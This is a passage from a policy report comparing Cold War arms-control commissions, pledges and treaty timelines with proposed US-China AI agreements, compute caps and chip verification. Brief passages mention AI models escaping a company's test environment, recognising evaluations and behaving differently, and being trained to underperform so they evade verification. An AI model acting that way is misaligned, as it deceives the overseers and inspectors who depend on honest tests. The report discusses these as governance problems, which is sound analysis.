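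In the same speech, Bush made a proposal that did need Soviet agreement, asking both countries to eliminate all land-based missiles with more than one warhead. The Soviet Union was especially strong in these missiles. The National Security Archive's *Record of the Main Content of Consultations* (1991) describes how American and Soviet officials discussed both subjects in Moscow on 6 October. The American under secretary of state, Reginald Bartholomew, declined to negotiate over the steps each side was taking by itself on tactical weapons, but offered to share the schedule for destroying the warheads. When the talks turned to multiple-warhead missiles, a Soviet general, Fyodor Ladygin, immediately objected that removing them would turn an even balance of strategic warheads into a two-to-one American lead.

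The governments put that ban into START II, which they signed 15 months after the speech but which never entered into force. Bush's unilateral withdrawals took nine months.

### What nobody defined or checked

The presidents never said exactly which weapons counted as tactical or what it meant to eliminate one. They agreed on no inspections, and nobody even had a reliable starting figure. In November 1991 American intelligence put the Soviet stock at between 7,500 and 15,000 tactical warheads, while other estimates went as high as 21,700. The starting figure matters because Yeltsin promised fractions:

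warheads to destroy = starting stock × promised fraction

If nobody outside Russia knows the starting stock, nobody can work out how many warheads half of it would be.

In 2007 a Russian general, Vladimir Verkhovtsev, said Russia had cut tactical nuclear weapons by 50% in the air force, by 60% in the missile defence troops and by 30% on the navy's nuclear submarines. These percentages roughly match or exceed Yeltsin's promises, but no outsider could confirm them. In 2018 the Russian foreign ministry put the total cut at 75% and said the remaining weapons were in central storage on Russian territory. In 2023 Vladimir Putin announced that Russia was moving tactical nuclear weapons into Belarus.

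The main dispute is about the ground forces. In its 2020 compliance report, the State Department concluded that Russia was keeping nuclear warheads for its short-range SS-21 and SS-26 missiles and no longer felt bound to eliminate them. The department based this on intelligence and statements by Russian officers. In 2005, one Russian general had told the Americans that he could not say Russia would carry out all its pledges.

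At the Moscow meeting, Bartholomew asked whether the Soviet Union would have no nuclear warheads left for any ground-launched missile below intercontinental range. The Soviet deputy foreign minister, Alexei Obukhov, said yes, so vague wording does not explain this dispute. Russia appears to have changed its mind as its conventional forces weakened and NATO's looked stronger. Because the pledge was political, the United States had no formal way to object. The two governments have not discussed the matter substantively since the mid-2000s.

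Still, the State Department thought Russia had kept its promise to gather the warheads into fewer sites and had probably made the reductions it declared. Bush got most of what he wanted from the pledges in the first year, when the danger of losing warheads was greatest, but they were much less useful as a permanent limit.

### A binding treaty five months after Chernobyl

The Chernobyl reactor exploded early on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government announced the accident only on the evening of 28 April, after instruments at a Swedish power station detected the radioactivity. Government experts met in Vienna in late July and finished a draft convention by the middle of August. The IAEA adopted it on 26 September, five months after the explosion.

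The convention needed the consent of only three states to enter into force, and it received that on the first day. It entered into force on 27 October, according to the IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986). Measured the same way as the missile treaties, it took about two months from the first talks to signature and another month to enter into force.

Governments had reason to hurry because the fallout had crossed dozens of borders. They also asked little of one another. If an accident may send a dangerous amount of radioactive material into another country, the state where it occurred must report what happened, when and where, and then supply data on the release. It does not have to close a reactor, change a design or admit an inspector. The duty does not cover accidents with nuclear weapons, though a state may report them voluntarily.

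The experts also had existing text to work from. In January 1985 the IAEA had published voluntary guidelines on reporting such accidents, and much of the convention follows them. A shock can make governments want a treaty within weeks, but it helps if most of the text already exists.

The low threshold also makes the convention look faster than it was. In October 1986 it bound only the states that had already consented. The Soviet Union ratified it that December and the United States in September 1988, almost two years after signing. It now has 136 parties, including a few international organisations, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)*.

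On the same day, states adopted a second convention, the IAEA's *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident or Radiological Emergency*, which entered into force in February 1987. It too was easy to accept, because each state decides whether it can help and on what terms.

Rules on how to run reactors took far longer. Governments adopted the Convention on Nuclear Safety in June 1994, eight years after Chernobyl, and it leaves detailed standards to each country.

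The reporting duty also has a weakness, because the state that had the accident judges whether it is serious enough to report. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium. No government admitted to being the source. Scientists later traced the cloud to the southern Urals, where Russia has a large reprocessing plant, but Russia denied responsibility. The levels in Europe were too low to harm anyone, so it is doubtful whether the convention required a report.

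### What an American president can promise alone

The president can sometimes limit arms without Congress as well as without negotiations. The U.S. Code's *Policy formulation* section forbids action under any statute that would "obligate" the United States to limit its armed forces or armaments in a militarily significant way, except by treaty or with further legislation. The joint resolution on Nixon's Interim Agreement met this requirement in 1972. Bush's withdrawals were militarily significant, but they created no obligation to another country. He ordered American forces to bring the weapons home as commander-in-chief, and he could have reversed the order.

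A later president can reverse such a withdrawal by announcement. In 2010 the Obama administration retired the nuclear cruise missiles that American submarines had once carried, but in 2018 the Trump administration announced plans for a new one. Deploying it at sea in peacetime would reverse part of Bush's 1991 withdrawal. Reagan likewise needed only an announcement to stop observing SALT II.

Ratification protects against this less than one might expect. Trump's first administration left at least 12 major international agreements, five of them ratified treaties, according to *Congressional and Supreme Court Restraints on Treaty Termination* (2023). In December 2001, George W. Bush announced his decision to leave the ABM Treaty. In the same statement, reprinted in the National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives 6.2* (2026), he repeated a pledge to cut deployed American strategic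 warheads. Russia wanted that pledge in a binding text, and five months later the two presidents signed SORT, which made it binding.

Leaving a treaty is usually slower and more public than abandoning a political pledge. The ABM Treaty required six months' notice of withdrawal, whereas a government can quietly stop keeping a pledge, and other governments may need years to be sure that it has.

### Which AI commitments could be this quick

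AI incident alerts are the closest match to the 1986 convention. Neither the United States nor China would have to give up any models or chips to warn the other about an AI system that had escaped control. The two governments could probably make alerts through their new incident channel legally binding within a few months if they wanted to, especially if experts drafted the reporting thresholds beforehand.

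A duty to report AI incidents would be harder to enforce than the 1986 convention's duty to report nuclear accidents. Radiation from Chernobyl set off alarms in Sweden before the Soviet Union admitted the accident, but a foreign government might never notice that an AI model had broken out of a company's test environment. A report could also reveal to a rival what the model can do and how it got past the company's security. Both problems would be smaller if the duty at first covered only incidents that had already reached computers in the other country, because that country might detect them anyway.

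A promise to keep humans in charge of nuclear launches is more like the pledges of 1991. No government appears to want an AI system to make that decision, so governments give up almost nothing by promising not to allow it. Biden and Xi still took a year to make the promise, which suggests that diplomacy can be slow even when the subject is easy. The promise is also harder to check than the 1991 withdrawals, because outsiders can't inspect the software in a command centre the way a crew can see whether its ship still carries nuclear missiles.

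Unlike the 1991 withdrawals and the 1986 convention, limits on AI development would restrict frontier models, the systems that companies and armed forces most want. A developer who secretly trained past a cap could gain a large advantage, so each side would insist on verification, which takes time to negotiate.

An American president would also have less power to act alone. Bush commanded the forces that held the weapons, but private companies train the leading AI models, and a presidential promise to China would not by itself compel them to stop. A cap on commercial models is probably not a limit on "armaments", so the arms control statute might not require a treaty, but the president would still need some legal authority over the companies. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Harry Truman could not seize steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress.

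An AI disaster could change what governments are willing to give up. Soviet leaders valued their nuclear artillery as a bargaining chip until they feared losing control of it, and then within days they offered to destroy it. But after Chernobyl, governments took only months to agree to report nuclear accidents and eight years to agree on reactor safety. If they responded to an AI disaster in the same order and at the same pace, companies could train many new generations of models between the two treaties.

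## Permanent commissions that interpret and update limits

Governments also have to adapt a treaty after it takes effect, when weapons change or one side doubts that the other is complying. From 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union gave this work to permanent commissions of officials from both countries. The later commissions could rewrite technical rules without new approval from the US Senate. None of them could change a treaty's main limits or decide anything without the governments' agreement.

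### Three commissions and their powers

The two governments set up the first of these bodies in December 1972 with a text of six short articles, the *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of a Standing Consultative Commission* (1972). Each side appointed a commissioner and a deputy, with as many staff as it wanted. The commissioners met in Geneva at least twice a year, and either could ask for an extra session. Under regulations the commission adopted in May 1973, they took turns in the chair, could create working groups, and kept the proceedings private unless both agreed to publish them.

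The ABM Treaty gave this commission seven tasks, which the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979) reproduces. Five required the two sides only to "consider" something, such as a doubt about compliance or a proposed amendment. Another was to exchange information voluntarily. Only one task, setting procedures for dismantling weapons, required them to "agree upon" anything.

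START I's Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission had firmer deadlines. Under the *Protocol on the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission*, either side could call a session, and the other had to answer within 14 days. For an urgent doubt about compliance, the other side had to answer within seven days and could delay the proposed date by at most ten. A government that asked to meet in a week would have its meeting within 17 days. It could also ask to visit the suspect site.

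New START created a third body, the Bilateral Consultative Commission. The State Department fact sheet *Bilateral Consultative Commission (BCC)* (Bureau of Verification, Compliance, and Implementation, 2010) sets out its rules.

| | Standing Consultative Commission | Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission | Bilateral Consultative Commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | ABM Treaty and Interim Agreement | START I | New START |
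| Members | United States, Soviet Union | United States, Soviet Union, then four successor states | United States, Russia |
| Meetings | At least twice a year | On request | At least twice a year, unless both agree otherwise |
| Discussions | Private | Confidential | Confidential |
| Written agreements | Private unless both agree | Public unless the commission decides otherwise | Public unless the commission decides otherwise |
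| Changes to the text | Could only consider amendments | Technical changes | Technical changes |

None of the three had its own inspectors. Each government collected its own evidence and decided for itself whether the other was complying (Podvig and Woolf, *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control*, 2019).

START I's commission could begin work as soon as the two presidents signed the treaty, 40 months before it entered into force, because they had agreed to apply the relevant articles provisionally. This proved useful when the Soviet Union dissolved and the commission went from two members to five. Its first agreement, in October 1992, adapted the procedures so that the United States and at least one other member could sign a decision and send it to the rest. A government that did not reply within 30 days was bound by the decision, unless one of the governments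 that signed it had ruled this out, according to the U.S. State Department's *Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission Agreement Number 1*.

### Changing the rules without an amendment

Amendments to START I and New START had to be ratified in the same way as the treaties themselves, but the treaties' commissions could make some smaller changes without ratification. The protocol on START I's commission let the commission's members amend that protocol by agreement, provided the change did not affect substantive rights or obligations. Article XV of New START applied the same test to the treaty's whole Protocol, which held the detailed rules on data, inspections and dismantling. The commission could not change the limit of 1,550 warheads because it was in the treaty's main text.

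In October 2015, New START's commission used this clause to extend the deadline for the two sides' annual discussion of which missile-test data to exchange, from 65 days after the start of the year to 120. In April 2017 it revised the list of American radiation detectors that inspectors could use. Both changes took effect the day the commissioners signed them, according to a collection of texts that begins with the Bilateral Consultative Commission's *Agreement Number 1* (2012).

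Most of the commissions' agreements were minor. The second agreement under START I replaced a single Russian word in the inspection rules and corrected the number of Soviet missiles in one category from 60 to 66. By October 2009, START I's commission had reached Agreement 56, on how to end the monitoring of a Russian missile factory, according to a diplomatic cable reproduced in Scoop's *Start Follow-On Negotiations, Geneva* (2009). New START's commission signed eight agreements between 2012 and 2017.

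The two governments could move the boundary between technical and substantive changes if both wanted to. START I banned adding warheads to an existing type of missile. In 2007 Russia tested its single-warhead Topol-M with several warheads and declared it a new type, the RS-24. New types were supposed to look different enough for inspectors to tell them apart, but these two were essentially identical. By that December the commission had agreed that Russia would mark the RS-24's launcher with paint and attach a red box to the front of its container.

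Podvig and Woolf think that the missile would normally have counted as a violation, and that it let Russia deploy hundreds more warheads than it otherwise could have. Washington apparently chose not to make an issue of it. A commission can keep a treaty in force by interpreting its wording loosely. An AI commission could do the same for a new chip or training method, and outsiders might not learn for years how much it had conceded.

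### Disputes in the 1970s

The Standing Consultative Commission first met on 30 May 1973, according to the CIA's *Standing Consultative Commission (SCC)*. Thirteen months later, on 3 July 1974, the two governments signed its procedures for dismantling missile launchers and missile defences. This was slow, given that both sides had already agreed to give up the equipment. The commission later wrote procedures for replacing missile defences and moving a defensive site, and for sending urgent messages about nuclear accidents.

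The commission also dealt with accusations of violations. Sidney Graybeal, a former American commissioner, told the Senate committee in 1979 that the United States had raised eight questions about Soviet compliance, four of which he considered important. The Americans suspected that the Soviet Union had tested an air-defence radar against missiles, was building extra silos, had replaced small missiles with a type that was too large, and was late in dismantling old launchers.

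The Soviet side stopped the radar activity soon after the Americans raised it, and the new silos turned out to be underground control centres. In 1976 the Soviet government admitted it was behind with the dismantling and caught up within months. The argument over the large SS-19 missile was about a definition that the Interim Agreement lacked and SALT II later supplied. Graybeal thought only one Soviet complaint was legitimate. It concerned shelters that the Americans had put over their Minuteman silos during construction, and the United States eventually made the shelters smaller.

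Graybeal credited much of this to privacy, which let the two sides clear up an ambiguous sighting before anyone outside called it a violation. Robert Buchheim, the commissioner at the time, agreed. Both men had run the American side of the commission and spoke while Carter was trying to get the Senate to approve SALT II, so they had reasons to praise the commission. Still, the disputes they described ended without either government leaving the agreements.

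### A radar and a cruise missile

The commission had much less success with a radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. The ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outward, so that they could not guide a nationwide missile defence. The Krasnoyarsk radar stood far inland, and the United States raised it in the commission in 1983. The Soviet side replied that the radar was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty permitted. Its representatives later conceded in the commission that the radar would be poor at this.

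Three members of the US Congress visited the site in 1987. They found that the radar's position broke the treaty, but largely agreed that it could not direct a missile defence. The Soviet government offered to stop construction or use the radar for another purpose. American officials insisted on demolition and reportedly warned that the Senate might otherwise reject START. In September 1989, the same month as the Wyoming meeting on START, Gorbachev wrote to Bush agreeing to dismantle the radar.

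The Soviet leader, who wanted the START treaty, settled the dispute after about six years. Podvig and Woolf still give the commission some credit, because its discussions had left both sides agreeing on what the dispute was about.

The INF Treaty's commission never resolved the dispute over Russia's 9M729 cruise missile. The treaty banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and the United States concluded that Russia had tested the 9M729 beyond 500 kilometres. It raised the matter with Russia in 2013, but the commission did not formally meet on it until late 2016. The United States publicly identified the missile only in late 2017 and never released its evidence. Russia denied the violation and made counter-accusations. Inspections under the treaty had ended in 2001, so the United States could not use them to check the missile. It withdrew from the treaty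 in August 2019.

Anyone could see where the radar was, but the evidence of the missile's range came from past tests that only intelligence agencies had observed. Disputes over AI would more often resemble the one over the missile, because companies train and test their models out of sight.

### How common oversight is

Most arms agreements have weaker arrangements than these. In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Wan, Tefera and colleagues sorted 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 by level of oversight, using a database at the Alva Myrdal Centre in Uppsala. They did the work at a two-day research event in April 2026.

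| Level | What it means |
|---|---|
| Verified compliance | An independent body can check what states report |
| Demonstrated compliance | States report on themselves |
| Consultation | States can raise concerns, with no binding procedure |
| None | No oversight |

The lowest level had the most agreements, roughly 50, or nearly 40% of the total. Governments concluded 17 agreements with verified compliance in the 1990s, none in the 2000s, and two in the 2010s, including New START.

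These categories are rather loose. Wan and colleagues define verification as the work of an independent body, yet they count New START, whose inspectors worked for the two governments. A count of new agreements also leaves out inspections that continued under old agreements, such as chemical weapons inspections. But the fall from 17 to none is too large for a few disputed classifications to explain. Wan and colleagues attribute the fall to the loss of post-Cold War trust. If they are right, a verified AI agreement would need political conditions that have been rare since the 1990s.

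### What an AI commission would need

Missile commissions could manage with two sessions a year because missiles changed slowly. At the latest doubling rate, the best AI time horizon more than triples in six months. Over the same period, the effective compute available under a fixed cap would grow by a factor of about 1.7 if algorithmic progress is threefold a year, and 3.2 if it is tenfold. With monthly sessions, it would grow by only 10% to 20% between meetings. Governments accepted deadlines of a few weeks in START I's rule for urgent sessions, although they expected to use the rule only in a crisis.

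The commission would need a permanent technical staff, because frequent meetings would be pointless without new evidence to discuss. The United States and the Soviet Union each relied on their own experts, which worked because both had large military laboratories. An agreement that restricted AI companies could not rely on those companies' own experts, so a joint staff would have to test models continuously, preferably before companies start using them.

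That requires access, which companies and governments would resist for fear of losing secrets. New START's 2017 agreement on radiation detectors offers a partial model. If an American or Russian detector turned out to measure anything other than neutrons, the inspectors had to remove it from the country. Each side could put its own seals on the cases. Inspectors could therefore answer a narrow question, such as whether an object was nuclear, without learning how the other side built its warheads.

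An AI commission could similarly agree on a test that shows only whether a model exceeds a threshold. The result would be less trustworthy than a neutron count, because a model may recognise the test and behave differently, or its developer may have trained it to underperform. To guard against this, the commission's staff would probably also need to see training records.

The commission would also need some authority over numerical limits. The START clause would not be enough, because the amount of computing power a country may use is plainly a substantive right. New START's rules on missile-test data are a better precedent. The treaty capped the exchange of data at five launches a year, and its commission chose the actual number, as in the Bilateral Consultative Commission's *Decision on the Number of Launches of ICBMs and SLBMs* (2012). An AI treaty could similarly let its commission set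 the compute cap within a fixed range. Senators would have approved the whole range in advance, so they would probably demand a narrow one.

### Scientific panels on AI

Two international bodies already assess AI, but neither supervises an agreement. The *International AI Safety Report*, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs, first came out in January 2025. About 100 experts contributed, including a panel nominated by 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD. The writers soon decided that one report a year could not keep up with the field, so they published shorter updates in October and November 2025, before the second edition in February 2026.

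The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. It appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026, with the United States voting against. The panel must produce an annual summary report, and its mandate excludes military uses.

| | *International AI Safety Report* | UN scientific panel |
|---|---|---|
| Main report | About once a year | Once a year |
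| Shorter updates | Two between the first editions | Its chairs can brief the General Assembly up to twice a year |
| Right to test models or see company records | None | None |
| Power to change a rule | None | None |

The safety report's schedule is the more useful precedent, but its first update came more than eight months after the first edition, long enough for the time horizon to grow about fivefold at the latest rate. Both groups mainly review other people's research, so they depend on what companies choose to publish. Neither is formally linked to a binding limit, as the ozone treaty's assessment panels are.

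A scientific panel could still help an AI commission by giving governments a shared account of the facts. The dispute over the 9M729 missile was so hard to settle partly because the American and Russian governments had no such account. The panel could cover general questions, such as how fast training methods are improving, while the commission's staff dealt with particular companies and models. The American vote suggests that Washington would prefer a smaller group to a UN panel.

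### When a member stops cooperating

A common objection to permanent commissions is that they work only while their members want them to. Podvig and Woolf largely agree, since in their three cases the governments' commitment to arms control mattered more than the technical facts.

New START's commission kept reaching agreements as relations between the United States and Russia worsened. The two sides signed their fifth agreement on 28 February 2014, as Russian troops were seizing Crimea, and three more by October 2017. During those years they made no progress in their dispute over Russia's 9M729 missile. Both still wanted New START's inspections, so they kept fixing small problems with them. A commission can let governments cooperate on narrow matters when they could not negotiate a new treaty.

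The commission held its last session in October 2021. The two governments arranged another for November 2022 in Cairo to discuss restarting inspections, but Russia called it off shortly beforehand and never agreed to a new date. Three months later, Russia suspended its participation in the treaty. The United States could accuse Russia of violating the rule requiring two meetings a year, but the rule gave it no way to make Russia attend.

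New START's limits kept some value after its commission stopped meeting, because a cap of 1,550 warheads was as strict in 2025 as in 2021. A compute cap would lose value faster. If an AI commission stopped meeting for four years and methods became three times as efficient each year, developers could get about 80 times as much from the same compute. An AI treaty would therefore depend more on its commission than New START did, and its drafters would have to decide in advance what happens to the limits if one government stops attending.

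## Draft AI agreements and how they handle change

Researchers have already proposed rules for changing the limits in an AI treaty, and one group has written a complete text. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written for the research institute MIRI, contains fifteen draft articles. Scher and colleagues accept that governments are not yet willing to sign them. The draft would stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task, until developers know how to do it safely, which could take decades.

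The United States and China would lead a coalition and form its Executive Council, which could admit other members later. A technical body under a Director-General would coordinate inspections and propose changes to the numbers.

| Training compute | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Approved methods only, with written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
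| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden |
| Above 10²³ FLOP of further training on a model that predates the agreement | Forbidden |

Scher and colleagues set the limit at 10²⁴ FLOP, which between 50 and 100 models had already passed by mid-2025. They chose a limit below the frontier because nobody knows how much compute would produce a dangerous model, and because training methods will have improved by the time an agreement takes effect. The limit therefore already allows for some negotiating delay.

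Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be kept in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s could perform 10²² operations in about a week but would need two years for 10²⁴, so it would be hard to break the main ban with a small hidden cluster.

The draft leaves the definitions of AI chips and chipmaking equipment to annexes that nobody has written, along with the rules for how inspectors would monitor factories and medium-sized training runs. START I's negotiators spent years on rules of this kind, so governments could still need a long time to finish a treaty, even starting from a fifteen-article draft.

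### Changing a limit in a day

If waiting would create a security risk, the Director-General could immediately change the compute thresholds, the cluster size that members must declare, or the boundaries of forbidden research. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it, and either the United States or China could veto it. The ozone and chemical weapons treaties need many months for a comparable change. Even if methods improved tenfold a year, a fixed cap would lose only about a fifth of its strictness in 30 days.

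The weakness is that the threshold returns to its old level on day 31 if the two governments disagree. The Director-General's emergency power would therefore work better alongside a cap that falls automatically than as a substitute for one.

Amendments to the main text would take effect as soon as the Executive Council agreed, without ratification. This is fast enough for AI, but American senators would probably object, since amendments to START I and New START needed the same approval as the treaties themselves. Coalition members outside the Executive Council would also have to accept amendments they could not vote on. All members would meet to review the agreement every three years, an interval that Scher and colleagues admit may be too long.

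### Research that would erode the limits

The draft also restricts research into better ways to train general-purpose AI, methods for spreading training across many sites, more efficient AI chips and new ways to make them. Without these restrictions, the compute limits would soon become ineffective. If training methods became three times as efficient each year, the 16 chips that at first needed two years to train a model at the limit could, two years later, train an equally capable one in 81 days. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, about as much as two years of ordinary progress.

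Officials would divide restricted research into work to be monitored and work to be banned, and could move the boundary as the field changed. Research on specific uses, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal. To check compliance, inspectors would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Inspectors could track that many people, but a handful of researchers exploring a new approach on ordinary computers might escape notice.

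One of the draft's assumptions is already out of date. It lets companies keep running existing models, partly because the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem able to do much AI research. By November 2026, METR thought that AI doing AI research probably explained most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic. A treaty signed now would have to control what existing models work on as well as the training of new ones. Scher and colleagues had hoped to avoid this harder kind of monitoring by acting early.

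### A threshold that triggers an audit

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a conditional treaty. Government AI safety institutes would set and revise a compute threshold and examine every model above it during development. If an institute found an unacceptable risk, the state would have to make the developer pause. As under the EU's AI Act, an outdated threshold would mean that some harmless models were tested, not that they were banned.

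The other proposals they reviewed set the threshold for regulation between 10²¹ and 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range. Researchers also disagree about how often to revise the threshold. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil would have governments review it in Geneva at least once a year, while Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler suggest revisions as often as every couple of months.

The conditional treaty depends heavily on the tests. Britain's institute has said that evaluations cannot currently certify that a system is safe. For security reasons, each institute may be able to closely examine only models developed in its own country, so the United States would have to trust China's evaluation of a Chinese model. Scholefield and colleagues expect the institutes to recognise one another's results, but do not explain what would happen if the institutes disagreed.

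Some researchers think treaties would take too long and prefer codes of conduct and declarations. Others favour a framework agreement. Matthijs Maas and José Jaime Villalobos recommend that such an agreement list its future protocols at the outset, with a timetable for negotiating each. That might prevent a delay like the one under the climate convention, whose first binding emissions limits took effect 13 years after governments signed it.

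### How an agreement might end

Finke examined the ending and withdrawal clauses of arms and environmental agreements, from the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 to the Paris Agreement on climate change. None specifies the conditions under which its limits would no longer be needed. Some, including START I and New START, had expiry dates, but those dates did not depend on whether the danger had passed.

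Finke proposes an AI agreement that would run for five years while a new organisation works out conditions for relaxing the compute cap. One possible condition is that developers build a capable model that determined testers cannot induce to produce harmful output. Another is that researchers can fully explain a capable model's outputs. The governments would then have to agree on the conditions. If they failed to agree, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

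Postponing the conditions is sensible because it would let governments first see how safety research progresses under the limits. But the plan deals only with raising the cap. If methods became three times as efficient each year, then after five years a fixed cap would allow models that would originally have needed 243 times as much compute. The agreement would therefore also need a way to lower the cap during those five years.

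A government could leave the agreement on four months' notice. Finke imagines a country outside the agreement that has obtained enough chips for a training run at the cap and starts building a data centre. The fastest construction so far took about four months, so a member that gave notice on the first day could resume unrestricted training when the data centre opened. The notice period allows no extra time to discover the construction or decide how to respond. Four months falls at the 28th percentile among 86 international agreements in an earlier study by Barbara Koremenos and Allison Nau, so most require longer notice.

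The MIRI draft requires 12 months' notice before withdrawal, during which the departing state would have to give up its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment or make them permanently unusable. Finke wants members to be able to respond to an outsider, while Scher and colleagues want to stop a member from leaving in order to race. A treaty could serve both aims by allowing four months' notice when an outsider was demonstrably building a large data centre and requiring 12 months otherwise.

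### Chip rules that expire

Aarne and Petrie would build some of the rules into the hardware. A security processor attached to each AI chip could prove how the owner had used the chip or block forbidden uses. Governments would still have to keep renegotiating which chips needed these processors, because nobody could physically stop a country with its own factories from making chips without them.

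In one version, each set of rules would last for a fixed period, such as three months. All the approving governments would have to sign the next set, and chips that did not receive it would lock. A majority could extend the old rules to avoid a shutdown whenever talks stalled.

That works badly with two governments. A majority of two is both of them, so either could threaten to shut down the other's chips by refusing to sign. If one signature were enough, either could secretly keep its own data centres on the old rules after agreeing to stricter ones. Aarne and Petrie suggest always allowing a basic level of computing to make a deadlock less damaging, but expect this to be very hard to build into early versions.

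### How long the verification tools would take

These chips do not exist yet, and developing them could take longer than negotiating the treaty. Scher and colleagues draw on a 2024 report by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers for several of their estimates.

| Task | Estimated time |
|---|---|
| Locate the large data centres | Days or weeks |
| Develop weaker checks built into chips | Months |
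| Develop checks that could withstand covert attacks by a capable government | 2 to 5 years |
| Then fit them to existing chips | 1 to 2 years |
| Or produce new chips that contain them | About 4 years |

Scher and colleagues saw no significant progress in the year after that report, so they still expected development to take two to five years. They made the estimate for fitting existing chips themselves, assuming that governments already know where the chips are. Together, development and fitting would take three to seven years. The SALT I talks took two and a half years, and the SALT II talks took just over six and a half.

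Governments could start with cruder methods. Inspectors could stay in the data centres, with tamper-proof cameras and meters that record power use. Slow cables between chips would let companies run models but make large-scale training impractical with 2025 methods. Owners would have to switch off chips if inspectors could not tell what the chips were doing. A treaty using these methods would not have to wait for new chips, but the United States and China would have to admit foreign inspectors to sensitive sites from the start.

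Registering the chips would also take time. The draft gives members 120 days after entry into force to register every cluster above 16 H100s, but under the schedule in its appendix, authorities would register clusters of 10,000 chips on the first day, clusters of 100 by day 100, and clusters of 16 only in the second year.

### Two calendars for talks that open in January 2027

The calendars below are an illustration, not a forecast. They assume that the United States and China open formal talks on a compute cap in January 2027, although neither has announced any. One follows the timing of New START, which was signed after 11 months of talks and entered into force 10 months later. The other follows SALT I, which was signed after 30 months of talks and entered into force about four months later.

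Both calendars assume that a freeze text is ready when the talks open and that inspectors need eight weeks to start work, as they did in Iran. Eight weeks is optimistic, because inspectors already knew Iran's nuclear sites well. The treaty's cap then falls every six months, starting six months after entry into force.

| Step | At New START's speed | At SALT I's speed | What could run in parallel |
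|---|---|---|---|
| Talks open | January 2027 | January 2027 | Each side's count of its own chips and research on verification tools |
| Freeze begins | March 2027 | March 2027 | The main talks |
| Signature | December 2027 | July 2029 | Drafting of annexes and training of inspectors, both before signature |
| Entry into force | October 2028 | November 2029 | Preparation of national laws, during the talks |
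| Chip register due | February 2029 | March 2030 | Approval at home, if both sides apply this article provisionally from signature |
| First reduction of the cap | April 2029 | May 2030 | Measurement of algorithmic progress, from the start of the freeze |

A treaty has to be signed, approved and brought into force in that order, but most of the technical work can start before then. If research on secure chips began with the talks, the chips would be ready between January 2030 and January 2034, so on either calendar the treaty would have to rely on inspectors and cameras at first.

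The governments would have to renew the six-month freeze three times to cover the 19 months of the faster calendar, and five times to cover the 32 months of the slower one. The nuclear test moratorium collapsed after 34 months, only two months longer than the slower calendar requires.

Slow approval after the cap is fixed weakens it more than slow negotiation beforehand, so a longer negotiation does not necessarily leave the cap weaker. If negotiators set its level on the day they sign, the first reduction comes 16 months later on the faster calendar but only 10 months later on the slower one, because approval of SALT I took less time. If methods improve threefold a year, the cap would weaken by a factor of about 4 in 16 months and 2.5 in 10 months. At a tenfold annual improvement, the factors would be about 22 and 7.

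The faster calendar suits American politics better, because the treaty would enter into force three months before Trump's term ends in January 2029. On the slower calendar, a new president would inherit unfinished talks, as Ford and Carter did during SALT II. But the faster calendar assumes the pace of New START, whose negotiators had an earlier treaty to copy. At the pace of START I's last stage, which took 22 months, the parties would sign in November 2028, the month of the presidential election. Neither calendar includes the time needed to agree to hold talks, which was almost three years for SALT I.

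### Whether cheating would pay

A government could sign an agreement, hide some chips and keep developing AI in secret while its rival stopped. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, explains why even a government that wanted to comply might cheat. If Beijing held its companies back while believing that American laboratories were secretly advancing, it would have a strong reason to break the agreement, and Washington would have the same reason if it suspected Chinese laboratories. Wagman, who used to run Israel's authority against money laundering, accepts that perfect verification is impossible and argues that an agreement should make cheating easy enough to detect, and its consequences serious enough, that complying is the better choice.

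Aarne and Petrie offer a simple model of when that would be true. They give continued cooperation a value of 1, and both losing the race and a catastrophe a value of 0. Cheating does not pay if:

*V* × (1 − *r*) × *w* < 1

Here *V* is the value of winning the race, *r* is the chance that an unrestrained race ends in catastrophe, and *w* is the chance that the first side to cheat wins. If *V* is 1.5 and *r* is 10%, a government should comply unless cheating gives it at least a 74% chance of winning. If *V* is 2 and *r* is unchanged, that threshold falls to 56%. With *V* still at 2, raising *r* to one third raises the threshold to 75%.

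These inputs are guesses, and the model assumes that both governments see the same risks. A leader who values victory highly and thinks catastrophe unlikely would cheat. Early detection helps because it lowers *w*. But if AI speeds up AI research, even a short head start could be very valuable, so inspectors would have less time to find a violation.

A government could also break the agreement openly, since it would still have its chips. The MIRI draft allows members to respond with sanctions and, as a last resort, with sabotage or military strikes on data centres. That threat might deter a small country, but it is barely credible against the United States or China, because both have nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues also mention switches that would let each power permanently disable the other's chips, but they left this option out of the draft.

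### Giving up a lead

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would end the American lead in AI. An American president would have to give up an advantage in what may be the most important technology of the century, and China its second place. The two countries would also have to enforce the limits on everyone else. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States and China stopped without doing so, the next competitor would catch up in a couple of years. On the slower calendar, that could happen before the treaty entered into force.

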